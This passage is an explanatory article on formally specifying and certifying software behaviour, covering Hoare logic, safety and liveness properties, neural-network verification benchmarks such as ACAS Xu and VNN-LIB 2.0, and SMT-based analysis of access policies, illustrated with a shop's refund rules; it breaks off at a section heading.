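# Certifying what software components can and cannot do: specifications, formal guarantees and behavioural envelopes

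## What does it mean to certify how a component behaves?

Certifying a software component means stating precisely what it will do or will never do under given conditions, and providing evidence that other people can check. The idea comes from program verification, which took shape around the end of the 1960s, when a few computer scientists began to treat the text of a program as something they could prove theorems about. Chip designers now use verification methods routinely (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). Applying these methods to components that nobody wrote line by line, such as neural networks, is newer and much harder.

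A component is any part of a software system with defined inputs and outputs: a rule engine, a neural network, an AI agent. Take a small one, which decides refunds for an online shop. Each request carries the amount *x* that the customer asks for, the price *p* that the customer paid and the number of days *d* since the purchase. The component returns a payout *y* in dollars, with *y* = 0 for a refusal. In one version, a programmer wrote the rules:

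```
if d ≤ 30 and x ≤ p and x ≤ 500
then y := x
else y := 0
```

The shop made the other version by training a small neural network on several years of refund decisions by its staff. The written version is a rule-based component, while the trained version is a learned component because its behaviour comes from data instead of written rules.

### Writing the requirement down

A specification states precisely what a component must do or must never do, and under which conditions. Ordinary language is poorly suited to this. *Understanding Cedar policies*, published by the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, describes a language for access rules and uses a refund tool as an example. The requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule tests for `amount < 500`, so a request for exactly $500 is refused. The explanation below the rule says "less than $500", which matches the rule but contradicts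 the requirement. The difference is small, and nobody would notice it without writing both versions down exactly.

The standard form for exact statements of this kind is due to the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, joined a program to an assertion about the values before it runs and an assertion about the values afterwards. In today's notation:

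$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

If *P* (the precondition) is true before *C* starts, then *Q* (the postcondition) is true when *C* finishes. Hoare stressed that the assertions usually don't fix a particular value for each variable. They state general properties and relationships, so *Q* can be a range. For the refund component, a sensible triple is

$$\{x \ge 0 \,\wedge\, p \ge 0\}\; C\; \{0 \le y \le \min(p, 500)\}$$

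The written version satisfies this. By Hoare's rule for assignments, whatever must be true of *y* after `y := x` must be true of *x* beforehand, so the branch that pays needs 0 ≤ *x* ≤ min(*p*, 500). The test for that branch ensures *x* ≤ *p* and *x* ≤ 500, and the precondition ensures *x* ≥ 0. The branch that refuses sets *y* to 0, which is in range because *p* ≥ 0. These are the only two branches, so the claim holds for every request that meets the precondition.

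Without the precondition *x* ≥ 0, a request for −$20 made within 30 days passes all the tests, and the payout is −$20. Depending on how the payment system handles negative numbers, the shop may end up charging the customer. Verification researchers call such a case a counterexample, which is a concrete input or sequence of events that breaks the specification.

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, used preconditions and postconditions to settle who is at fault when this happens. He compared them to the terms of a Paris courier service. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kg and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the package is too heavy, the courier has no obligation. In software, the caller must satisfy the precondition, and the routine must then satisfy the postcondition. A request for −$20 is therefore a bug in the checkout page that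 sent it, while a payout of $600 on a valid request is a bug in the refund component. The shop could also remove *x* ≥ 0 from the precondition and have the component test for it. Meyer regarded that choice as a pragmatic division of labour, and he objected only to checking in both places, since redundant checks add code that can go wrong. But somebody has to make the choice, because the routine has no obligation when the precondition isn't met.

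For a component in real use, the precondition expands to include what engineers call operating conditions, the inputs and surroundings that a guarantee covers (regulators often say operational design domain). For the refund component, these would require that amounts are in dollars, that *p* comes from the shop's own payment records, and that each order produces at most one request. The last condition is needed because the triple above covers only a single call, so a customer who files the same $400 request five times can collect $2,000 without violating it.

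### "Must never" and "must do"

To rule out the repeated request, a specification must describe whole runs of the system. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides such requirements into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For example, "The payouts on one order never add up to more than its price" is a safety property, and "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property.

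Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They model a run as an infinite sequence of states σ and a property *P* as a set of runs. *P* is a safety property if, for every run σ,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \beta : \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

where σᵢ is the first *i* states of the run and β is any continuation. In words, a run that breaks the property does so at some identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. The excess refund sits in the log with a time next to it. There is no such point for "every request eventually gets an answer", because a request that has waited a year might still get its answer tomorrow. (Add a deadline of one day and the requirement turns into a safety property, since a breach shows after 24 hours.) Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of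 a safety property and a liveness property, so one can always split a requirement this way.

Ordinary requirements often have both a safety part and a liveness part. "Pay every valid request in full" has a safety part because a wrong refusal violates it as soon as the component issues the refusal. It has a liveness part because the component might never answer. A Hoare triple captures only the safety part, and Hoare said it should be read with the proviso that the program terminates.

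Anyone reading a certificate should check which part it covers. The newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties. Cedar comes close to this by design because it denies any action that no policy permits. With no policies loaded, a Cedar engine prevents overpaid refunds by blocking every refund. The `< 500` slip errs in the same direction. It stops any customer from getting more than $500, and its only mistake is to deny refunds of exactly $500.

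The compensating advantage of safety properties is that one can prove them without predicting what the component will do. In Lamport's example, two processes share a buffer with room for *b* messages. One puts messages in, the other takes them out, and which of them moves next is arbitrary, so nobody can predict how many messages the buffer will hold at a given moment. Lamport proved that the number always stays between 0 and *b* by finding conditions that imply this, then showing that they hold at the start and that no step by either process can make them false.

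The range from 0 to *b* is a behavioural envelope, a set of behaviours that the component never leaves, even if nobody can predict which of them will occur. The refund triple also describes one. It may be impossible to predict whether the trained version will pay $120 or $135 on a given request, but that doesn't affect whether it can ever pay $501. However, an envelope can provide very little information. For example, a component that picks payouts at random between $0 and $500 would also stay within the refund envelope.

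### Three strengths of evidence

Suppose the shop wants to back the claim that payouts stay within the envelope. The easiest evidence to gather is a set of tests on chosen cases. If 10,000 test requests produce acceptable payouts, then strictly speaking, the shop can conclude only that the claim holds for those requests. A failed test is much more informative, because one counterexample refutes the claim. This is why Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

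Dijkstra was exaggerating a little, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an online essay on the remark, points out: if the set of inputs is finite, one can try them all, and the tests then amount to a proof. Dijkstra knew this, but he also knew how long it could take. His university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testing every request to the refund component would take less time, but still too long. If *x* and *p* can each take a million values (every cent up to $10,000) and *d* can take 365, there are about 3.65 × 10¹⁴ possible requests, which would take more than eleven years to test at a million per second. If the component also read the customer's complaint, exhaustive testing would be hopeless.

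A statistical bound covers requests that nobody tested, but it limits only their overall failure rate. The shop draws requests at random from a stated distribution, such as last year's requests, and counts failures. If 3,000 independent draws produce none, it may conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that distribution is below 0.1%, since a component with a higher rate would pass all 3,000 draws less than 5% of the time. At a million requests a year, a rate just under 0.1% still allows nearly 1,000 bad payouts. The bound also holds only while requests keep coming from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover those from a fraudster hunting for odd inputs.

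A proof covers every input in a stated set. The argument about the two branches was a proof. It uses no input distribution or confidence level, and it covers the fraudster's request along with everyone else's. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues on checking autonomous systems, covers the methods in roughly this order, starting with the search for failures, then estimates of failure probability, then formal methods.

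A certificate backed by stronger evidence is not necessarily better, because the strength of the evidence is separate from the strength of the claim. A proof that payouts never exceed $500 gives no information about whether the money goes to customers who deserve it. A random sample that experienced staff have checked by hand gives quite a lot, so for many purposes the shop should prefer the sample.

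### Verifiers and the trusted base

A certificate is checkable evidence that a component meets a specification, such as a proof or a statistical bound. People rarely write the proofs by hand. Hoare needed twelve formal steps for a tiny program that divides by repeated subtraction, and he called the result excessively tedious. Instead, people usually use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a component meets a specification or to find a case where it does not. Seshia and colleagues describe a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check, and returns yes or no. Verifiers typically give a counterexample when the answer is no, and some also provide a proof when it is yes.

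Many verifiers can answer "unknown" as well as "true" or "false", the three outputs listed in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025). A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. Certification depends on soundness. The paper defines completeness more narrowly, as returning "true" whenever the property holds, and notes that a search for bad inputs is complete by this definition if it reports "true" whenever it finds none. Such a search can miss a bad input and certify a broken component.

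Sound but incomplete verifiers are common for neural networks, and they sometimes fail to certify a component that meets its specification. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of neural networks, describes the usual cause. The verifier computes bounds that are certain to enclose the network's real values but are too loose to settle the question. Suppose the trained refund component never pays more than $480, but the verifier can only show that it stays under $530. The verifier then returns "unknown", and the shop gets no certificate even though the component meets the $500 limit.

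Even a sound "yes" depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the certificate to hold but that the certificate does not prove. Hoare included the compiler and the hardware unless someone had proved them correct too. For the refund component, the trusted base would also include the payment records that supply *p*. AWS's rule lets only the user "John" process refunds, so it also depends on the service that attaches that name to a request.

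The verifier is also part of the trusted base. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark in which every property is false and some counterexamples are deliberately hard to find. A verdict of "proved" on this benchmark probably means the verifier has a bug. Szász and colleagues add to the trusted base the arithmetic of the machine that runs the network. Verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision.

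### Why the trained version is harder

Hoare began his 1969 paper by claiming that one can, in principle, work out every property of a program from its text by deduction alone. Strictly, this is true of the trained refund component too, because a neural network is a program that multiplies, adds and compares, and the shop has all of the component's weights.

The network lacks structure that bears on the question. In the written version, the number 500 appears once, in a test that guards the only line that pays out money. A reader can point to it or use it in a proof, and a manager who wants a limit of $400 can change it. A network with three inputs and two layers of 50 units has 2,801 weights and other adjustable numbers, and none of them is the limit. If its payouts stay below $500, that is because the staff rarely or never went higher and training reproduced the pattern. The pattern might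 well not hold for some combination of price and date that never occurred in the shop's records. Unless someone analyses all the arithmetic together, the only way to check such a component is to go back to testing it, by feeding it inputs and looking at the outputs.

Dijkstra made the same distinction about his multiplier. He argued that one can only sample the behaviour of a mechanism treated as a black box, and that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use its internal structure. He concluded that programmers should build programs whose structure makes the demonstration possible. Ordinary neural network training has no step that does this. Seshia and colleagues list further obstacles: nonlinear operations, thousands of parameters or more, and systems that keep learning. If the shop retrains its network every month, a proof about last month's weights does not apply to the current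 network.

The Hoare triple carries over unchanged, since nothing in it depends on how *C* was made. The envelope from $0 to min(*p*, 500) means the same for the network as for the rules. But a shop's most likely reason for training a network is to judge from the customer's complaint whether the goods really arrived damaged, and nobody knows how to write "really arrived damaged" as a postcondition. Seshia and colleagues suspect that for some learned components it is impossible to write a formal specification.

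## How is a specification written for a component that was learned from data?

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual view that developers turn to machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm that leads from one to the other. A complete specification would have to say what the correct output is for every input. For a network that finds cars in camera images, it would have to state which of all possible arrays of pixels show a car, and nobody can do that. The labelled training images can't serve as the specification, because they give the right answer only for those images.

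People therefore write partial specifications, which restrict the component's answers without defining the correct one for each input. The shop can't define damage, but it can require that the payout never exceed the price or depend on the customer's name.

### Requirements on one run and on two

*Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) classifies such requirements along four dimensions. A requirement can apply to a whole system or to one component. It can be Boolean (met or not met) or quantitative (met to some degree). It has a purpose, such as robustness or fairness. It can be a trace property, which can be checked on each run separately, or a hyperproperty, which requires comparing runs. This last distinction matters most for writing the formula because it determines how many times the network appears in it.

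An input-output limit needs only one run. If *f* is the network, *B* a set of inputs and *S* the set of acceptable outputs, the requirement is

$$\forall x:\; x \in B \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in S$$

The $500 cap on refunds has this form. So do some of the requirements that the aerospace company Collins wrote for a network that estimates a mechanical part's remaining working life. These require the estimate to lie in an expected range if the sensor readings lie in certain ranges.

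Local robustness is the requirement that small changes to one given input x̂ do not change the answer, or change it only slightly. Cordeiro and colleagues write it as

$$\forall x:\; \|\hat{x} - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\| \le \delta$$

For a classifier, the right-hand side usually becomes "*f* picks the same class for both". For images, ε usually limits how far each pixel may move, and an ε of 1/255 is one brightness step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Training a classifier for a larger ε can reduce its accuracy. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, included image classifiers trained to be provably robust. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one design had an accuracy of 83.54% when trained for ε = 2/255 and 57.19% when trained for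 8/255, on the same set of small photographs.

Seshia treats local robustness as a trace property because x̂ is a particular input, so *f*(x̂) is a known constant and a single bad *x* is enough to break the claim. If x̂ also ranges over all inputs, the requirement becomes global robustness, a hyperproperty that is usually too strong for a classifier. Any classifier that gives at least two answers over a continuous range of inputs has a boundary, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a newer version that allows the answer to change between nearby inputs, but only near the boundary, where the network's confidence is low.

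Monotonicity compares two runs of the same network. If input *i* goes up and everything else stays the same, the output must not go down:

$$\forall x, x':\; x_i \le x'_i \,\wedge\, (x_j = x'_j \text{ for all } j \ne i) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x')$$

Database systems use networks to estimate how many rows a query will return, and a query can't return fewer rows than a narrower one it contains. For refunds, the inequality on the right would be reversed for *d*, since waiting longer shouldn't raise the payout.

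Fairness between matched inputs has almost the same shape. Let input *a* record a protected attribute such as the applicant's sex, in a network that rates loan applications:

$$\forall x, x':\; (x_j = x'_j \text{ for all } j \ne a) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x')$$

This rules out direct use of the attribute, but a network could still infer it from other inputs, such as the applicant's job or postcode. Seshia lists this individual fairness alongside group fairness and counterfactual fairness. Group fairness requires the probability of an outcome to be independent of the attribute across a population, so no single pair of applications can refute it, and checking it requires a distribution of applicants. Counterfactual fairness requires the decision to be the same in a world where the attribute had been different, so checking it requires a model of what else about the applicant would have changed.

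The two runs can also belong to different networks. For networks *f* and *g* with one output each, the simplest relation is

$$\forall x \in B:\; |f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

This would help the shop that retrains its refund network every month. If the shop has proved that last month's network *f* never outputs a refund above $480, and then proves that the output of this month's *g* is always within $5 of *f*'s, then *g* never outputs a refund above $485. For classifiers, the corresponding requirement is that both networks predict the same class or the same few top classes.

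### The ACAS Xu properties

The oldest benchmark in neural network verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Katz (2018) explains in *Verification of ML* that its logic was too complex to write by hand, so the developers had a 2 GB lookup table, which they compressed into networks of 3 MB. Agreement with the table was therefore a nearly complete specification for the networks. But it would not specify what a network does between the table's entries, and it would carry over any mistakes in them.

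The system has 45 networks, each for a different combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are vertically separated. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ to the intruder measured from the drone's heading, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the drone's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns five scores, for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

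The benchmark has ten properties. Cordeiro and colleagues, who count nine, report that the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software formulated them. Property 3 is an input-output limit. In words, if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone, the network doesn't advise "clear of conflict". In symbols,

$$(\rho, \theta, \psi, v_{\text{own}}, v_{\text{int}}) \in B_3 \;\Rightarrow\; y_{\text{COC}} > \min(y_{\text{WL}}, y_{\text{WR}}, y_{\text{SL}}, y_{\text{SR}})$$

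where *B*₃ is a box with one interval for each input. "Directly ahead" becomes a narrow interval around θ = 0, and "moving towards" becomes a range of ψ close to 180 degrees. Somebody had to decide how many degrees off the nose still count as directly ahead, since the English sentence doesn't settle it. The property also leaves the choice of turn open, so a network that picked the wrong turn would still satisfy it. *Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced a solver for networks of this kind, used ACAS Xu as its case study.

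### Where the meaning gets lost

A specification is easy to write for ACAS Xu because its inputs are the quantities engineers care about. A camera image is a grid of brightness values, and no formula over those values defines "every image of a pedestrian". According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the usual substitute is a small region around each training image. A proof then covers images that differ from a training image by at most ε in each pixel.

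That set is a poor match for the intended one. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than ε, so the new image is outside the region even though its meaning is the same. Many images inside the region contain noise patterns that no camera would produce. Seshia shows a street sign that a network labels "bird house" after a slight change to the image, and asks whether such changes can occur in practice and how they would affect the system around the network.

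One remedy is to vary the scene instead of the pixels. Let *s* be a description of a scene (where the camera is, how the light falls) and *R* a renderer that turns it into an image. Semantic robustness then requires that similar scenes get similar answers:

$$\forall s, s':\; s \approx s' \;\Rightarrow\; f(R(s)) \approx f(R(s'))$$

Specifying inputs through a renderer is closer to what people mean, but the guarantee then depends on the renderer being correct, and the regions can still be tiny. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots in VNN-COMP 2026, tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves. Typical limits on that movement are 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees. The camera on a moving robot surely shakes by more than a hundredth of a millimetre.

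Specifications are even harder to write for language. The safeNLP benchmark covers two chatbot filters, one that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine and one that recognises medical questions. Ideally, the specification would be "if the filter recognises a question, it also recognises every sentence that means the same". To turn this into a formula, the benchmark's designers produced variants of each sentence that the filter should recognise, by changing characters and words and by having the language model Vicuna rewrite whole sentences. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, turned each variant into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture the sentence's meaning. The designers then drew the smallest box around these embeddings in a 30-dimensional space. The filter, a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units, must recognise every point in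 the box.

The box differs from the intended set of sentences in several ways, some more harmful than others. Most points in it are probably not the embedding of any sentence, which only makes the requirement harder to prove than it needs to be. (Cordeiro and colleagues give a simpler case of this, which they call the embedding gap. If 0 stands for "yes" and 1 for "no", the interval between them also contains 0.97, which stands for nothing.) A paraphrase that nobody generated may have its embedding outside the box, and then the proof doesn't cover it. The worst case is a sentence with a different meaning whose embedding falls inside, because a proof for that box guarantees that the filter gets that sentence wrong.

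Seshia and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by specifying the whole system instead of the component. For a car with automatic emergency braking, Seshia writes the requirement as G(dist(ego vehicle, env object) > Δ), where G means "at all times", so the car must keep more than a distance Δ from any object. The formula doesn't refer to pixels or the network that reads them. It also helps identify which of the network's errors matter, since a misread image is harmless if the car would have kept its distance anyway. This works because distance is a physical quantity. It helps much less with a chatbot, where the requirement on the whole system ("tell users that you're a machine when they ask") is itself about meaning.

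### Writing it for a machine: VNN-LIB 2.0

Verifiers usually read the specification from a text file in the VNN-LIB language and the network from a separate file in the ONNX exchange format. The assertions in a VNN-LIB query describe a violation of the property, so the property holds if the verifier shows that no input satisfies all of them. The person writing the query therefore has to negate the requirement by hand. If they forget, the verifier will report an input that meets the requirement as a counterexample.

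Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allowed only one network, with one input array and one output array, so it could express a limit or local robustness but could not directly express monotonicity or a relation between networks. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) describes the same restriction in the higher-level specification languages of the time. People got around it by changing the network, for instance by merging two networks into one file or adding a connection that copied the inputs to the output so that an assertion could relate them. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that the merged file no longer matches the files that run in deployment. They also fault version 1.0 for having no number types and no formal grammar, which led to incompatible variants across solvers. Its queries also had no defined meaning, so nobody could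 prove that a solver answers the question in the file.

In version 2.0, a query declares its networks before it makes assertions about them. This is how the shop could ask whether waiting longer ever raises a refund, leaving out the version line and the bounds on the inputs:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  A float32 [1,3])
  (declare-output B float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
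  (declare-input  C float32 [1,3])
  (declare-output D float32 [1,1]))
(assert (== A[0,0] C[0,0]))
(assert (== A[0,1] C[0,1]))
(assert (<= A[0,2] C[0,2]))
(assert (< B[0,0] D[0,0]))
```

The inputs are *x*, *p* and *d*, in that order. The assertions describe two requests with the same amount and price, where the request made at the same time or later gets the larger payout. `equal-to` requires both declarations to refer to the same model file, so the solver can reuse results from one copy for the other. For a retrained network, the author would write `isomorphic-to`, which means that the two networks have the same structure but possibly different weights. A query can also declare several inputs and outputs, or name a value inside the network and constrain it.

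The type `float32` requires the solver to use the same rounded arithmetic as the network. Many solvers compute with exact real numbers instead, and Roy and colleagues didn't want to exclude them. The specification's author can therefore declare every value as `real`, which permits the solver to ignore rounding and records that the result may be unsound. An assertion can't compare numbers of different types, such as a 16-bit number and a 32-bit one. So if a compressed network returns a different number type from the original, the author can compare their outputs directly only by using `real`.

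ONNX has no formal semantics either, and it keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of what any network format must supply, including its number types and the function that each model computes. They checked their definitions for consistency in the proof assistant Agda. Their approach gives each query an exact meaning, provided that ONNX is given a formal semantics. A working group was formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but it had not announced a release date by the time of the paper.

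VNN-LIB 2.0 still can't express some requirements. A query can only test whether inputs with certain features exist, so it can't express group fairness, which is about probabilities. Arithmetic is still limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication. A benchmark on power grids had built sines and cosines into the network because VNN-LIB lacked them, and version 2.0 doesn't add them. Version 2.0 has been adopted quickly, but mostly for kinds of property that could already be expressed. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions. Only four others, with 200 of the competition's 3,618 problems, came in version 2.0 alone, including one on monotonicity and one on pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure.

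### Checking the specification itself

A verifier can't check whether a specification matches what its author meant, so people have to check that separately. The easiest check is for requirements that are trivially true, as "if *P* then *Q*" is when nothing satisfies *P*. If the shop swaps two bounds and asks about requests with 30 ≤ *d* ≤ 0, a sound verifier will report a correct but worthless proof, because no request meets that condition. To catch this, the author can run the query with only the assertions about the inputs, which should be satisfiable. Even if they are, they may cover far too few cases. The version 1.0 query that Roy and colleagues print as an illustration requires every input variable to be at least 0.0 and at most 0.0, so it covers exactly one point.

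A specification should also reject components known to be bad. A network that gives every input the same answer is locally robust, monotone and fair by all the formulas above. In safeNLP, a filter that answered "yes" to every sentence would meet all 1,080 requirements, because they all concern sentences it should recognise. The ACAS Xu properties, by contrast, rule out a network that always advises a strong left turn. That network satisfies property 3 but violates another property, which requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

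Someone who knows the domain has to judge whether the numbers are right. Such people supplied the ACAS Xu properties, but not many of the properties in other benchmarks. The power-grid benchmark was designed to check whether a network's worst errors stay within an acceptable tolerance. Its designers acknowledge, in a description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, that their changes to the inputs don't exactly match physical laws. They adjusted the size of these changes and the tolerance according to how easily a standard attack found violations. This makes good test problems for verifiers, but a grid operator would want the tolerance to be based on what the equipment can withstand. Experts may find it impossible to review a file of several thousand assertions, so it probably helps to show them concrete cases from the edge of the input box, such as an intruder aircraft five degrees off the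 nose, and ask whether the rule should apply.

The same goes for text that a language model contributes to a specification, as Vicuna did for safeNLP. Someone has to read the paraphrases, because if Vicuna rewrote "are you a robot?" as "do you like robots?", the box would grow to include the new sentence, and the verifier would receive only a slightly larger box, with no sign that the meaning had changed.

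## How is the range of behaviour of a rule-based component worked out?

Someone who has read every rule of a component may still not know what it can do, because the outcome depends on how the rules combine. Suppose the shop drops its single refund rule and writes three new ones:

1. Any customer can get a refund of up to $100.
2. A premium customer can get a refund of up to $500.
3. A flagged account never gets a refund.

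Each rule is clear by itself, but together they give two answers for a flagged premium customer who asks for $50 and none for an ordinary customer who asks for $300. People therefore have to infer what the component can do, either from its rules or by watching it run. The AWS slides *Access Control Verification for Everyone* (2020) describe the first method as "using the rules of a system to logically infer its possible behaviors".

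### Asking a solver for a forbidden refund

The usual method is to translate the rules into a formula and pass it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where the theories cover things like numbers and text strings.) Let *x* be the amount requested, and let "premium" and "flagged" be true or false. The component pays when

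$$\big(x \le 100 \;\vee\; (\text{premium} \wedge x \le 500)\big) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{flagged}$$

This formula contains two decisions that the three rules left open. The flag overrides both permissions, and a request that no rule permits is denied. Somebody has to check that the component works this way, because the solver's answer applies only to the formula.

The shop wants to know whether any refund can exceed $500. As in VNN-LIB, the query describes a violation, so the solver looks for values that make the formula true together with *x* > 500. If *x* > 500, then *x* ≤ 100 and *x* ≤ 500 are both false. Both permissions therefore fail, whatever the value of "premium", and the component pays nothing. The solver reports "unsatisfiable", which proves the limit for every amount and every account.

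Now the shop adds a fourth rule, "a customer can get a refund if a manager approves it":

$$\big(x \le 100 \;\vee\; (\text{premium} \wedge x \le 500) \;\vee\; \text{approved}\big) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{flagged}$$

With *x* > 500 the first two permissions still fail, but the third no longer depends on *x*. The solver reports "satisfiable" and returns a counterexample, such as *x* = 501, approved = true, flagged = false. A refund of $50,000 would also work. The old rules are unchanged, but none of them set a $500 limit on all refunds. That limit held only because neither of the first two permissions went higher, so any new permission could remove it. To keep the limit, the shop could add a fifth rule that refuses every refund above $500, since refusals override permissions.

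With so few options, a person could check every case by hand. But forty yes/no options have 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 × 10¹², and testing a million per second would take almost 13 days for each amount. A solver doesn't have to list them. In the first query, the assumption *x* > 500 ruled out both permissions, and would have done so for every setting of any other options. When a solver does have to guess, and the guess leads to a contradiction, it works out the few values that caused it. It then records that those values can't occur together, which rules out every combination that contains them. This still takes exponential time on some formulas, but rules that people write for other people to follow usually have enough structure to avoid that.

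### Faults that need no specification

A solver can also look for patterns that would suggest a fault in any set of rules. Let *C*ᵢ be the condition under which rule *i* applies.

| Fault | Question for the solver | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting rules | Can *C*ᵢ and *C*ⱼ both be true, when one rule permits and the other refuses? | A flagged premium customer asks for $50 |
| Redundant rule | Is there no case where *C*ᵢ is true and every other permission fails? | "Premium customers can get up to $80" |
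| Unreachable rule | Is *C*ᵢ never true, or true only where a refusal overrides it? | "Flagged accounts can get up to $20 for damaged goods" |
| Missing rule | Can all the conditions be false at once? | An ordinary customer asks for $300 |

A hit in this table isn't always a mistake. The conflict in the first row is intentional, because the shop wants the flag to take precedence. The unreachable rule is more worrying, since whoever wrote it probably believed some flagged customers would get their $20.

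AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a tool that runs checks of this sort on policies in Cedar, the access-rule language. It reports permissions that another permission makes redundant, permissions with contradictory conditions, permissions that a refusal cancels completely, and policy sets that refuse every request of some type. It also compares a new policy set with the old one, using the old set as the specification so that nobody has to write a separate one. In the example, a photo-sharing application has a single policy that lets owners view their photos and lets anyone view PNG and JPEG files that aren't private. A developer splits this into three tidier policies: owners can view their photos, anyone can view PNG and JPEG files, and nobody can view private files. The tool reports that the new set is less permissive. The refusal also overrides the owners' permission, so they can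 no longer view their own private photos, a change most people would miss on a quick reading.

### Access policies at Amazon Web Services

The largest use of this technique is probably in cloud computing, where customers write policies that decide who can read or change their data. AWS built a tool called Zelkova to analyse them. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, explain that a policy consists of statements that allow or deny access, and that a request succeeds if some statement allows it and none denies it:

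$$\Big(\bigvee_{S \in \text{Allow}} S\Big) \;\wedge\; \neg \Big(\bigvee_{S \in \text{Deny}} S\Big)$$

This has the same form as the refund formula, with user names, actions and file names in place of amounts. Zelkova's basic operation is to decide whether policy *X* is no more permissive than policy *Y*, which is true if the formula for *X* implies the formula for *Y*. A customer can therefore write a requirement as another policy ("nobody may have more access than this") without learning a second language.

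Backes and colleagues illustrate this with a university course. Policy *X* lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy *Y* lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova proves that *Y* permits everything that *X* permits. But *X* doesn't permit everything that *Y* permits, because under *Y* students can also open the class roster, and anyone on the internet who isn't a student of the course can read the answers. Some customers had tried to catch such errors by listing all possible requests, but soon found that there were too many.

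File names in these policies can contain wildcards, which makes the problem PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. In practice, Zelkova took under 160 milliseconds on 99% of queries, and AWS services called it many millions of times a day.

Most customers will never write down a requirement for Zelkova to check. With IAM Access Analyzer, a service built on Zelkova, they don't have to. *Stratified abstraction of access control policies* explains how the service condenses a policy into a short list of statements about who can reach a resource, so the customer only has to notice a statement that looks wrong. Even a built-in check needs a definition, so AWS had to decide what "public" means. According to *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024), one of the conditions is that the policy admits more than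 a set number of internet addresses. That number is a human judgement, like the number of degrees that count as "directly ahead" in ACAS Xu.

Policies interact with each other, as do the rules within a policy. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a role called Ace in account 111 that wants to read a photo store belonging to account 222. The store's policy grants access to account 111 without mentioning Ace, and a policy in account 111 passes that access on to Ace. AWS allows the request. Analysing only the store's policy would suggest that Ace has no access, since Ace isn't in it. Checking each policy separately and requiring both to permit the request would give the same wrong answer. This is the dangerous kind of error for a security audit, because the analysis reports open data as closed.

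Barnett and colleagues built a model of how AWS combines policies, with delegation as an explicit step. They checked it by running about 1,500 generated cases through the model, the real engine and a program they had written from AWS's public documentation. The model and the engine gave the same answer every time. This is good evidence that the two match, but tests don't prove it, so every proof that uses the model has to assume it. The documentation was wrong or incomplete in two cases, and AWS changed it. The model answers 99% of requests within 349 milliseconds.

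*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 conference talk by practitioners who had rebuilt a simplified Zelkova, argued that formal guarantees are likely unnecessary for access policies. That seems plausible for an organisation with a few short policies, where a text search for dangerous wildcards will find the common mistakes. It is harder to accept for cases like Ace's, where no single policy shows the access. ITWeb reports that AWS, by contrast, now sells Greenlight, a service that applies this kind of formal reasoning to AI agents.

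### Why Cedar is small

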